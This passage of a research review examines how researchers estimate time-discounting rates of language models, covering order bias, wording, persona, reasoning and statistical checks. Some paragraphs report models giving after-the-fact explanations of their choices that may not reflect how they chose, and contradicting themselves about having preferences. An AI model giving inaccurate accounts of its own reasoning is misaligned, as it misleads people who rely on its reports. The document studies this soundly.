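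Predicting choices at other delays requires a discount function with more than one parameter, such as a constant rate plus a fixed cost. *Survey of time preference delay discounting models* covers many candidates, including the fixed-cost and subadditive models, and groups them by number of parameters. More parameters will usually improve the fit, but four delays are too few to estimate many of them. Even in experiments with people, Benhabib and colleagues couldn't rule out either exponential or hyperbolic discounting for several participants once they allowed for a fixed cost.

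Describing a subadditive chooser requires a discount function of both payment dates, because the discount on a payment depends on which other payment the chooser compares it with. For other choosers, a function of the delay from today may be enough. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that AI agents may need different classes of function from those developed for people, and that researchers should check whether the fitted function stays stable across contexts. A good first check is to fit the function to choices where the sooner payment is immediate, then use it to predict choices where both payments are in the future.

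## How much do wording, option order and language change the answer?

A model's choices can respond to the return on offer and imply the same discount rate at every delay, yet that rate may change when the researcher rewords the question. A single rate therefore also requires that the model's choices stay the same when the prompt changes but the sums, dates and relevant information about the recipient do not. Suppose a model is choosing between $100 today and a larger sum in a year, and swapping the order of the options moves its switching point from $105 to $120. The implied rate then changes from 5% to 20%, so neither figure can be treated as the model's discount rate.

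### Which changes should matter?

The order of the options and the letters that label them carry no information about money or time, so they should not affect the model's choices. A persona or an instruction often carries relevant information. The sooner payment is more useful to somebody who can't pay this month's rent, and a model told to plan ahead should choose the later payment more often. In these cases, a change in the rate shows that the model has used the prompt, and the researcher only has to report which prompt produced which rate.

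The effect of the user's name is harder to classify. When Fish and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro Preview the user's name, its average discount rate was 13.0% for names stereotypically associated with women and 12.3% for those associated with men. They note that an international survey of people found a difference in the same direction. A market researcher who uses the model as a stand-in for respondents might want it to reproduce that difference, but a woman whose assistant makes choices for her probably would not.

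An instruction to reason step by step also leaves the payments unchanged, but it lets the model calculate a return. If the answer changes, the difference may only reflect better arithmetic. It makes sense to use the prompt that matches how people will use the model.

### How order bias can look like indifference

Suppose a model always picks the first option, regardless of what is offered. The table shows what Fish and colleagues' fitting routine would estimate from that model's answers to their one-year questions.

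| Order of the options | Share of later choices at every sum | Fitted rate and reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner option always first | 0% | 19%, 1.00 |
| Later option always first | 100% | 0.5%, 1.00 |
| Each option first half the time | 50% | 10%, 0.50 |

If the options always appear in the same order, a model that always picks the same position looks perfectly consistent and either very impatient or very patient. Balancing the order removes this bias from the average but also hides it, because choosing each option 50% of the time at every sum looks like indifference. An exact 50% split is one clue to the bias, since random answers to a question asked 20 times would typically miss 50% by about 11 percentage points. Reporting the two orders separately shows the bias directly, here as shares of 0% and 100%.

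A weaker bias is easier to mistake for noise. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could still wait a year for $104 or more when the later option comes first, but only for $108 or more when it comes second. Pooling the two orders would give the later option a 50% share from $104 to $107, a fitted rate of about 5.4% and a reliability score of 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also scored 0.89 on the one-year questions. Fish and colleagues' scores pool the two orders, so a score like this could come from order bias, random variation or both.

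Collecting more answers reduces sampling error but not order bias. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, the pooled curve still crosses one half at the correct switching point, but it is flatter than the curve for either order, so the fitted noise parameter μ is too high. If the bias is strong enough to decide every answer, there is no switching point to recover.

### Order bias in newer models

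Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported results for each option order for 30 models, in the test that offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. They combined ten deadline conditions, including one with no deadline, with three amounts for the later payment, eight descriptions of the situation, two label styles and both option orders, for a total of 960 prompts per model. The next table shows how often five models chose the later payment when the prompt set no deadline.

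| Model | Sooner option first | Later option first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was listed second, but its average of 55% makes it look nearly indifferent. The later sums offered yearly returns of about 18% to 40%, so a researcher who saw only the average might place the model's required return somewhere in that range. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed their answers much less.

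The same test shows that a model can have order bias on some questions and not others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose correctly when a deadline of one to five years ruled out the later payment, so it understood the task. It showed the bias when the question had no right answer, as with the questions researchers use to estimate a discount rate. A model can therefore pass a competency test and still show order bias on those questions.

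Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the version without a thinking mode that chose the undeliverable payment about half the time, had the opposite pattern. Without a deadline, it gave the same answer in both orders 92% of the time. With a deadline of one, two or five years, that figure fell to 6%, 0% and 6%, because the model nearly always chose the first option. The original Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, made a different mistake by choosing the undeliverable payment 76% of the time on average, and more often at longer deadlines.

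Changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" usually mattered less. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, though several other models were less stable under deadlines of one to five years. The description of the situation had a larger effect on some models. The eight descriptions differed, for example, in whether they made the decision-maker an individual, a committee or the head of a household, or stressed long-term thinking. Without a deadline, the share of later choices varied across the descriptions by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed for others.

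Some of that movement may be legitimate, since a prompt that stresses long-term thinking gives a reason to wait. But the descriptions also changed how often models chose correctly under a deadline. Most models did better when the prompt mentioned a committee or stressed tradeoffs, and worse when it presented a personal choice. Those differences are errors, because a payment due in ten years misses a five-year deadline however the decision-maker is described.

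### Languages and names

Early results suggested that wording could change the answer substantially. Goli and Singh found in 2023 that GPT-4 chose the later payment 16% of the time when it answered directly and 34.5% of the time when it first reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, its choices also responded more strongly to the interest rate, and the midpoints of the confidence intervals for the discount rate ρ fell from about 183% to 129% in languages that mark the future tense weakly and from about 208% to 139% in languages that mark it strongly.

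Language mattered even more. When GPT-4 answered directly, without reasoning first, it chose the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Goli and Singh found that the ranking of the 22 languages changed considerably between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with reasoning. If the ranking reflected a stable difference between speakers of these languages, it should have stayed similar at least between GPT-4's direct and reasoned answers.

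Under both methods, GPT-4 was still more patient in languages with weak future marking, as some studies of people have also found. But the gap between the two groups of languages shrank from about 25 percentage points to 10 when GPT-4 reasoned first, and the two confidence intervals then overlapped.

Malay and Russian were also the extremes for GPT-3.5, at 37.2% and 6.6%. GPT-3.5 ignored the interest rate, so different discount rates probably don't explain that gap. Goli and Singh had GPT translate the prompts, so an odd phrase in one translation could have affected both models in the same way. Asking the questions again with an independent translation would test this.

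Newer models were far more stable in Fish and colleagues' wording test. They added a sentence giving the user's name to the one-year questions, and repeated them with 36 names on six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The model used explained 97.9% of the variance in the fitted rate, while the name explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant. The only significant difference by gender or race was between men's and women's names on Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

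The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance partly because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was more than twice any other model's. If the six models' rates with names were close to their rates without them, that share implies that a model's fitted rate typically varied by about 0.4 percentage points from name to name. With the same variation but without Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the choice of model would explain only about 80%. The 0.4-point variation is small, and it is the more useful figure because it doesn't depend on how much the models differ from one another.

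But adding a name is a very small change. Every version kept the same currency, language, request for an explanation and description of the offers. Goli and Singh made much larger changes, to the language and the method of answering, and they used older models. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Running the 22 languages again on GPT-5 would give a fairer comparison.

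### Reasoning and personas

Reasoning before answering can make a model less patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched each question in the 27-choice questionnaire for the point where a model switches between the immediate payment and the later one. Qwen3-4B switched in 26 questions when it answered in one word, but in only 10 when it reasoned first. In most of the other 17, it kept choosing the immediate payment even when the later one was 20 times larger. Its reasoning for choosing $31 today over $85 in a week included "potential inflation". Qwen3-8B switched in more questions with reasoning (12) than without it (eight).

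The reasoning also sometimes contradicted the choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, explained why, and then chose $280 in 19 days. The recorded answer then depends on whether the researcher uses the explanation or the final choice.

These experiments also varied the persona given to the Qwen models. The default was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The second was a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and, like the heroin users in the original human study, was in a treatment programme. That study found a hyperbolic k of about 0.025 a day for the heroin users and 0.013 for the comparison group, so a higher discount rate would be a correct response to the second persona.

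With one-word answers, the persona raised k from 0.0025 to 0.0041 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 for Qwen3-8B. Both increases are about 1.6 times, close to the human difference of about 1.9 times, but one or two changed answers could produce an increase of that size. The questionnaire's scale moves in steps of roughly 1.6 times, and each question had only one answer because the software always took the model's most likely word.

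When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the heroin persona chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions and explained that waiting might help with recovery. The prompt mentions treatment, so this is a possible reading of it, but the patients chose the opposite way. The persona also chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, which is plainly an error. The persona therefore changed more than the discount rate, because this choice violates the condition that sooner is better.

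### Telling a model to think about the future

Mazyaki and colleagues measured how much instructions can change a model's choices. In September 2025 they reported results for 12 models, which they had told to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" in all subsequent answers. Each model then received a list of eight questions. The later option was always 20 cents in four weeks, while the sooner option, in one week, fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model replied with the number of the question where it first switched to the later option.

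They converted this number into a discount factor, averaged it under each instruction, and subtracted the present-oriented average from the future-oriented one. The factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented, but its answers to the same question varied widely, so this may be noise.

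These factors cover the three weeks between the payments. A factor of 0.95 means that 19 cents in one week is worth the same as 20 cents in four weeks, which is a ρ of about 144% a year. Anyone with a lower rate would also switch at the second question, so choosers with a ρ of 5% and 100% would give the same answers. The lowest factor, 0.62, corresponds to a ρ of about 400,000%. The measure can therefore show that a model follows an instruction, but not whether the instruction moves the rate from, say, 5% to 10%.

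The order of questions in a fixed list can also bias the answers. Mazyaki and colleagues always put the sooner option first and lowered its amount from one question to the next. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, which could reflect a steady preference or a tendency to reply with the same number. Reversing the order of the questions would distinguish these explanations, because a steady preference would then produce a different number.

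The two models that followed the time instructions also chose to wait more often as a finance minister and less often in a national disaster, which are reasonable uses of the information. None of the 12 models changed its choices when the prompt placed the person in Iran, the United States or Europe. Three places are too few to establish that location has no effect, and *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) notes the lack of a global study of models' time preferences.

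### Why do two tests of patience disagree?

Using a different set of questions can change the estimate more than changing a name or an instruction. Researchers have described models as patient based on two quite different instruments, the 27-choice questionnaire and Fish and colleagues' grid of offers. On the questionnaire, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B all had a k of 0.0016 a day, with 93% of answers consistent with that rate. Across the four Qwen conditions with one-word answers, k ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0041 and consistency from 85% to 93%.

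A k of 0.0016 looks tiny, but over a year it adds up to

365 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.58,

so $100 today is worth the same as about $158 in a year. On the grid of offers, the Claude and Gemini models needed only about $105 to $112. The models in the questionnaire study look patient because the human comparison group, with a k of 0.013, would need about $575.

The questionnaire is coarse, but not coarse enough to explain the gap. Its questions cluster at nine values of k, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues placed each estimate at a midpoint between neighbouring values. The values on either side of 0.0016 are about 0.0010 and 0.0025, so the amount that matches $100 today could be as low as $137 or as high as $191, both far above $112.

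The individual questions support the same conclusion. The lowest returns in the questionnaire are about 6%, 15% and 41% a year, with three questions at each level. A chooser with a ρ of 5% would wait in all 27 questions, and one with a ρ of 12% would take the immediate money only in the three questions at 6%. But if 0.0016 is the best-fitting k, the model must have refused to wait in at least two of the three questions at 41%, such as the choice between $54 today and $60 in 111 days. Otherwise a lower k would have matched more of its answers.

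The small sums are a more plausible explanation. The immediate payments in the questionnaire are between $11 and $80, so a fixed cost of waiting could matter a great deal. A chooser with a ρ of 5% who treats any delayed payment as $6 less valuable would refuse ten of the 27 offers. The best-fitting values of k would be 0.0010 and 0.0025, each consistent with 93% of the answers, which is very close to the results for Claude and Gemini. But the same chooser would also refuse every one-month offer in Fish and colleagues' grid, where the later sum is at most $105, while Claude 4.5 Opus was willing to wait a month for about 50 cents extra. A fixed cost can explain both sets of results only if it applies under one prompt and not the other.

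The prompts and the models remain possible explanations for the studies' different results. In the questionnaire, the Qwen models were asked to answer in one word as a person with average finances, while Fish and colleagues asked for a reasoned choice on a user's behalf. The Claude and Gemini versions may also have differed between the studies.

Whether a model appears to discount more or less steeply than people can depend on the instrument. In 2024, Ross and colleagues found that every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire results suggest that newer models discount less steeply. But when they searched for switching points, Qwen3-4B discounted more steeply than the human comparison group, with a median k of 0.018 against 0.013. A researcher could find out how much of the disagreement comes from the questions by giving one model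 both instruments under the same prompt and checking whether the rate from one predicts its answers to the other.

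## Are choices that pass these tests preferences?

A one-line program can meet every condition for estimating a discount rate (ρ). Suppose it takes the later sum if that pays more than 5% a year, and otherwise takes the sooner one. Its choices are never circular, they respond to the offered interest rate (i), and they give a ρ of 5% at every delay, however the researcher words the question. But few people would say the program has a preference about time.

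A language model could follow the same rule because its training text often mentions 5% as an interest rate, because it calculates what the money would earn in a bank, or because 5% is a sensible threshold to recommend to a user. Its answers would be the same in each case.

Fish and colleagues' competency test showed that models can easily apply a discount rate stated in the prompt. A model told to use 5% and a model that applies 5% without any instruction will give nearly identical answers, so the answers don't show where the rate came from.

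A good fit shows that one number summarises the answers and will probably predict answers to similar questions. Whether that number describes a preference depends partly on what "preference" means. Economists often use the word for any ranking that reproduces consistent choices, and in that sense even the one-line program has preferences. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to language models, while stating that the models don't want things in the way people do.

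A preference in a stronger sense stays much the same across situations and helps explain what the chooser does in them. Someone who wants to know how an AI agent will manage their savings needs evidence of a preference in this sense.

### Four explanations for the same answers

At least four explanations could account for a model's regular choices. The table shows what evidence would favour each.

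| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A stable tendency of the model | The rate stays similar in unfamiliar tasks that involve the same trade-off |
| A forecast of what people answer | The rate matches the model's predictions of other people's choices, and changes with the group of people in the prompt |
| Advice for an unknown user | The rate changes when the prompt describes the user's savings, debts or needs |
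| Recall of a known experiment | The rate changes when the same sums and dates appear in a setting that doesn't resemble the experiment |

These explanations can overlap. A model could recall an experiment and use it to predict how people answer. A habit of giving every user the same advice would also be a stable tendency.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain how they had answered the list of eight questions, in which the later payment is always 20 cents in four weeks. A DeepSeek model had switched to the later payment at question 7, where the earlier payment is 14 cents in one week. When asked how it knew to switch there, it replied that it had no preferences and no use for money. It wrote that it had recognized the list as a classic experiment and "estimated a discount rate that is commonly observed in such experiments". It added that it was trying to give a believable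 human answer.

This account combines recall with forecasting, but the model wrote it after answering, so it may not describe how the model chose. It also gives the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%. When the researchers repeated the list, the model gave a different answer. It described switches at questions 5 and 7 as equally typical of people, although they imply very different values of ρ, about 1,600% to 4,700% a year for question 5 and about 15,000% to 49,000% a year for question 7. Comparing the model's answers with people's answers to the same list would better test whether it was forecasting.

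Gemini first attributed its switch at question 6 to a "personal valuation" of a 33% return over three weeks. After a follow-up question, it replied that it had no preferences and had made up the example to illustrate typical human behaviour.

A model's denial that it has preferences is no more reliable than its claim to have them. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's choices implied different values for lives in different countries, and notes that the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

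In Fish and colleagues' results, the model was plausibly giving advice, because their prompt tells it to choose for a user. Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month and called this the most defensive choice, given that it knew nothing about the person's "specific financial cushion". But it also said the extra $5 wasn't worth the wait for "most users", so it was partly guessing about people in general. To test whether advice explains the answers, a researcher could describe the user's finances and let the model work out what they imply for the choice.

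Advice and forecasts are easiest to tell apart when they differ. In an example from the review by Frederick and colleagues, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but also takes $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. A financial adviser would rarely recommend giving up 10% to avoid a one-day wait. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on this example, 100 times each. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced the human pattern every time, Llama 3 70B did so 93 times, and GPT-4 always gave a consistent pair of answers.

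The first three models' answers are better explained as forecasts or recall than as good advice. Recall could also explain GPT-4's answers, since the literature describing the pattern also explains why it is inconsistent. The study suggests that training on human feedback also contributes, by making answers about preferences more human-like.

### Why a patient and an impatient person may answer alike

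Money questions may fail to measure patience even in people. Cubitt and Read raised this problem in 2007, and Cohen and colleagues discuss it in their review. Suppose someone can borrow and save at 5% a year and wants to spend as much as possible today. If offered $100 now or $108 in a year, they should still choose the $108. They can borrow $102.86 today and repay the loan with the $108, which gives them $2.86 more to spend now than the $100 would.

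A very patient person with the same bank should take $100 now over $103 in a year, because $100 in the bank would grow to $105. Both people therefore switch at $105, and their answers reveal only the market interest rate. Their patience affects when they spend the money, which the experiment doesn't record.

Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. Somebody who saves at 3% and borrows at 20%, and who can take $100 now or a larger sum in a year, should refuse to wait for less than $103 and should wait for more than $120. Patience can affect the choice only between those two sums. Experiments often find human discount rates well above market interest rates, so many people evidently don't reason this way. But a researcher who sees someone start choosing to wait at $105 can't tell whether the reason is the person's patience or the interest rates available to them.

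The problem is worse for a language model. A person's answers might roughly indicate when that person wants to consume things, but a model consumes nothing, so its answers can't indicate this. If the model is choosing for a user who can borrow and save freely, the market rate is the correct threshold, however patient the user is.

Most of Fish and colleagues' fitted rates are in the range of returns on ordinary savings and investments. We would expect this if the models were applying a market rate, but a fairly patient chooser could produce the same figures. Similarly, a model with a fitted rate of 4% may not be more patient than one with 7%, because the two may just treat different interest rates as normal.

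A researcher could test whether the model is applying the market interest rate by stating in the prompt that the user can borrow and save at 2%, and then repeating the questions with 9%. If the switching point for a one-year wait moves from $102 to $109, the model is applying the market rate. If the switching point stays at $105, something else determines it.

Researchers who study people sometimes avoid the problem by replacing money with food or tedious work, which participants can't deposit to earn interest. Doing the same with a language model would remove the market rate from the question, but the model would still be choosing between meals it can't eat or chores it won't do, so its answers could still be forecasts or advice.

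### What different researchers claim

Fish and colleagues conclude that when a model's competency and reliability scores are high, its fitted rate meaningfully indicates its preferences in the area tested. They intend the scores mainly for ranking models, and leave open whether the rate applies in other contexts. This claim doesn't require a model to want anything. A company choosing between two models could use the ranking whether it reflects a stable tendency or a habit of giving certain advice, as long as the ranking also holds in the company's own work.

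Within their questionnaire, the models' ranking is fairly stable across delays. The rank correlation between the 16 models' one-month and five-year rates is about 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order. But some pairs switch order. GPT-4o, for example, has a higher rate than Claude 4.5 Sonnet at one month and a lower one at five years, so which of the two is more patient depends on the delay.

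*Utility Engineering* makes the much broader claim that coherent choices show that value systems have emerged in language models. Its main evidence is how 23 models chose among 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. A single scale of values also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'.

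Coherence across unrelated outcomes is harder to dismiss than coherence about dated payments, because a one-line program can rank sums of money at different dates, but no short rule would rank 500 unrelated outcomes. Still, a model that consistently forecast the choices of one typical person could also produce a coherent ranking. The paper also found that the values of larger models resemble one another more closely, and suggests that overlapping training data is the cause. That explanation would hold whether models acquire values from the text or learn to predict what its writers would choose.

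Goli and Singh's warning against eliciting preferences directly from models was about measuring people's preferences, so it is compatible with both of these claims. Even if GPT-5 had a stable discount rate of 5% that ranked it correctly among models, a market researcher would be wrong to assume that customers have the same rate. A model that forecast customers' choices perfectly would be ideal for market research, but its answers wouldn't show how it would choose as an agent.

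### Patience in bargaining and job search

If a language model has a time preference in the stronger sense, that preference should also appear in tasks that don't ask about dated payments. Bargaining was an early source of evidence. In a standard bargaining game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum, which loses value for both of them with each round of delay. If both players value a payment one round later at a fraction F of its present value, the first proposer should get 1/(1 + F) of the total. That share is 53% when F is 0.9 and 67% when F is 0.5, so a researcher can calculate F from the split.

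Fish and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which two language models bargained in this setting. The study's preliminary, qualitative analysis concluded that the models had "some kind of internal discount factors". However, a split can also reflect a concern for fairness, which makes it harder to infer patience. An even split implies an F of 1, meaning that delay doesn't reduce a payoff's value, but a player who thinks equal shares are fair would also propose it. This is a concern with language models because Cook and colleagues found that most of the models they tested offered close to half the money in a game where a selfish player would offer none.

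Cook and colleagues also measured patience with a job-search problem that the economist John McCall introduced in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit payment and a job offer. The worker can take the job and earn its wage permanently, or wait for tomorrow's offer. Suppose that the benefit is $100 a day and that each offer is equally likely to be $150 or $250 a day. The worker is indifferent between taking a $150 job and waiting when

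150 = 100 × (1 − F) + 200 × F,

where F is now the value today of a dollar received tomorrow, and 200 is the average wage offer. The solution is an F of 0.5. A more patient worker has a higher F and holds out for the $250 job.

Across the models for which Cook and colleagues could estimate F, the average was between about 0.2 and 0.8. The basic version of the problem counts time in days, so an F of 0.8 means that money loses a fifth of its value with each day of delay. A ρ of 5% a year would give a daily F of 0.9999. Cook and colleagues suspect that models accept offers too early because their training rewards giving a satisfactory answer straight away. If so, the estimate measures a tendency to finish the task quickly, which may have little to do with how the model values money at different dates.

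These results don't show that questionnaire rates fail to transfer. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, none of which were among Fish and colleagues' 16, and they didn't compare the estimates with rates from money questions.

The job-search results also show that a clear threshold need not come from discounting. Gemma 3, one of the larger models, had a clear minimum acceptable wage in 1,080 trials, but a value of F could account for it in only 874 of them. Across models, many thresholds that no value of F could explain failed because they were below the unemployment benefit, so the model would have accepted a job that paid less than staying unemployed.

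Recall may also influence the models' choices. In early tests, many models immediately recognised the problem as McCall's, so Cook and colleagues rewrote it as the sale of an asset that pays a regular dividend, keeping the same mathematical structure. The estimated F was higher in the original version than in the rewritten one for Mistral Small 3.1 (by 0.46) and Gemma 3 (by 0.24), but lower for Phi 4 (by 0.38) and OLMo 2 (by 0.52).

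A stable tendency alone would have given similar estimates in both versions. Knowledge of the published solution may explain the differences, but the change of story may too. An unemployed worker has reasons to hurry that an investor doesn't, even when the prompt gives both the same numbers.

### Looking for preferences inside the model

Other researchers have looked for preferences in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Utility Engineering* used linear probes, simple formulas that use the activations to estimate how much a model values an outcome. For larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as values fitted directly to the choices did.

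Successful probes show that the activations contain information about the ranking. They don't show that the model uses this information to choose, or whose values the ranking reflects. A model forecasting a typical person's choices would also need to represent that person's values.

Changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its choices gives better evidence of a cause. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a direction in the activations that orders a model's lottery choices from cautious to risk-seeking. Shifting the activations toward risk-seeking lowered the implied discount rate, and shifting them toward caution raised it. Choices about time therefore depend partly on the same internal feature as choices about lotteries, which would be surprising if the model had memorised a separate answer to each kind of question.

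This feature need not represent patience, though. If a model treats the later payment as less certain to arrive, making the model more cautious will also raise the amount at which it chooses to wait. But according to Leng and Nguyen, more risk-averse people tend to be more patient.

Cook and colleagues had the same difficulty separating risk from patience. They adjusted the models' activations separately for patience and for risk tolerance, and found no material difference between the effects in the job-search problem. They could move Phi 4's estimated F over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but could hardly move Gemma 3's. Describing the worker's personality and background in the prompt had little effect on any of the models, though Cook and colleagues had expected the descriptions to suggest different levels of patience.

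### Does a fitted rate predict other decisions?

The closest evidence of transfer comes from preferences that don't involve waiting. *Utility Engineering* asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the replies with values estimated from paired choices. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that preferences measured in one format can predict answers in another, though the open-ended questions were still hypothetical.

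Fish and colleagues report some evidence of transfer from a different test, in which a model assigns workers to tasks and must trade off company revenue against equal pay. Companies whose models favoured equality also tended to have models that Americans rated as leaning more Democratic. That comparison covers only four companies, and their paper includes no equivalent for patience.

No published study appears to have estimated a discount rate from a model's money choices and then used it to predict what the same model does in a longer task. Managing a small company's accounts would be a good test. Suppose the model handles weeks of routine messages, and in one of them a reliable customer who owes $1,000 in 30 days offers to settle the bill with $980 today. Waiting for the full amount earns a return of about 28% a year. A model with a ρ of 5% should wait, and one with a ρ of 40% should take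 the $980.

The same task could help separate a fixed tendency from advice. If the company's accounts show that it is borrowing at 35% a year, it would do better to take the $980 and pay off some of its debt. A model that adapts its advice to the company would accept the early payment, while one that always applies its own rate of 5% would still wait.

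## How should a study check the conditions and report its estimate?

The order of the checks matters because most of them depend on earlier ones. For example, a researcher can't test whether a switching point moves with the dates before establishing that the model has one. The table gives a workable order and what to do if each check fails.

| Check | What to ask | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
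| Obvious answers | Nothing now or $1,000 in a year? $1,000 or $1,100, both in a year? $1,000 now or $1,000 in a year? | Drop the model, or change the prompt and start again |
| Option order | Every question in both orders, with the results kept apart | Report both switching points if each order has one, and no rate if position decides the answers |
| Monotonicity in the interest rate | At least five offered interest rates at each delay | Report no rate for that delay |
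| Bracketing | Rates at which the model mostly refuses to wait, and rates at which it mostly waits | Widen the grid, and report a bound if the model still never switches |
| Common shift of both dates | The same sums and the same gap, starting later | Give the starting date with every rate, or change the discount function |
| Stake size | Both sums multiplied by ten | Report a rate for each size |
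| Fit | One rate for all delays, compared with the observed choices | Report a rate for each delay, or change the discount function |

The questions with obvious answers should include one where the later payment is clearly better, because a model that always takes the earlier payment would get the others right. A model that answers 20 out of 20 correctly could still have an error rate of up to 14%.

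A model can answer perfectly when one option is clearly better and still have a strong order bias when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models by swapping the positions of two investments. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 pairs of questions. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive. A discount rate depends on the offers near the switching point, where the two options are about equally attractive.

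Buchanan and Foster remove the position bias by averaging the log odds from the two orders. Suppose a model takes the later payment 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The log odds are about 1.5 and −0.5, and their average, 0.5, corresponds to 62%. This works if position adds the same amount to the log odds in every question, but they found that the amount often varied with the options.

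Asking four models to reason before choosing increased the position effect in all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log odds, enough to turn an otherwise even choice into a 93% chance of choosing the first option.

It makes sense to ask the questions in two waves. The first covers a wide range of interest rates, to test monotonicity and find roughly where the model switches. The second adds answers near that point, because an answer to a question where the model's choices split 50–50 gives nearly three times as much information about where the switch occurs as an answer to one where they split 90–10.

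### When does a dip count as a violation?

Suppose a model waits in 60% of its answers at an interest rate of 10% and in 50% at 20%. With 20 answers to each question, a share near one half has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.11,

and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 0.16. The dip of 0.10 is well within sampling noise. For two questions chosen in advance, a dip would have to reach about 0.31 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Bringing the standard error of the difference down to 0.05 takes 200 answers to each question.

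A rule that rejects any chooser whose observed curve dips would reject almost every chooser whose true curve is flat or nearly flat. For example, a chooser with a 50% chance of waiting at each of the five interest rates satisfies monotonicity, but with 20 answers per rate, its observed curve will dip at least once about 97% of the time.

Isotonic regression tests the whole curve at once by finding the curve closest to the data that never falls. The method starts with the observed shares and averages any neighbours that are in the wrong order, repeating until no share is lower than the one before. If each share is based on the same number of answers, shares of 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90% become 20%, 45%, 45%, 70% and 90%.

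The distance between the observed shares and this curve measures the violation. To check whether sampling noise could explain it, the researcher simulates many data sets from the fitted curve, with 20 answers per question, and fits a new isotonic curve to each. If only 1% of the simulated sets lie at least as far from their own curves as the real one does, sampling noise is a poor explanation for the violation.

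A flat curve passes this test, so the study also needs to test whether the curve rises. The researcher can shuffle the answers among the interest rates many times and count how often the shuffled data rise at least as much as the real data. GPT-3.5's flat 22% would pass the first test but fail this one, so the researcher would stop before the estimated discount rate could diverge.

### What more answers cannot fix

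The standard error of 0.11 covers only the variation from asking the same question again, not the variation from choosing a different question. A model may tend to choose options that contain a particular sum or phrase, which would bias all 20 answers in the same way.

Statisticians handle this by treating the answers to one question as a group, or cluster. If r is the correlation between answers within a cluster of 20, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 19r. With an r of 0.1 the factor is 2.9, so 20 answers give about as much precision as seven independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.19. Asking the same question more often barely helps, so it is better to write several versions of each question, with slightly different sums and wording, and to resample whole questions when computing a confidence interval.

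Goli and Singh's 138,600 answers came from 1,386 questions and one model, so they are strong evidence about GPT-3.5 but very weak evidence about language models in general. Sampling a model 20 times gives 20 draws from one probability distribution, whereas 20 people would differ in their incomes and attitudes. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read that distribution from the scores the model assigns to "A" and "B", which takes a single run and leaves no sampling error. A study claiming that newer models are more patient must count each model as one observation, and models from the same developer may not be independent.

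Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate sampling noise from lasting inconsistency. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a short description of a user's priorities. They then asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. If both kinds of answer come from one set of dollar values, the price change must equal the difference between the two items' values, adjusted for their listed prices.

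The study asked each of 300 questions 15 times per model and found the dollar values that came closest to reproducing the average answers. It then simulated data in which those values were exactly right and the answers had the same scatter, and refitted the values to each simulated dataset. A model failed this check if the values fit its real answers worse than scatter alone would explain. Five of the six models failed in all nine combinations of product and user description, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four.

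The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the direct comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

Collecting more answers would not have closed these gaps. Ford and colleagues' flight tests use 38 questions to fit 19 values. If answers to the same question had a standard deviation of $30, sampling noise alone would cause a typical error of about $5.50 with 15 answers per question and $2.70 with 60. The extra answers would not reduce any lasting disagreement between the questions.

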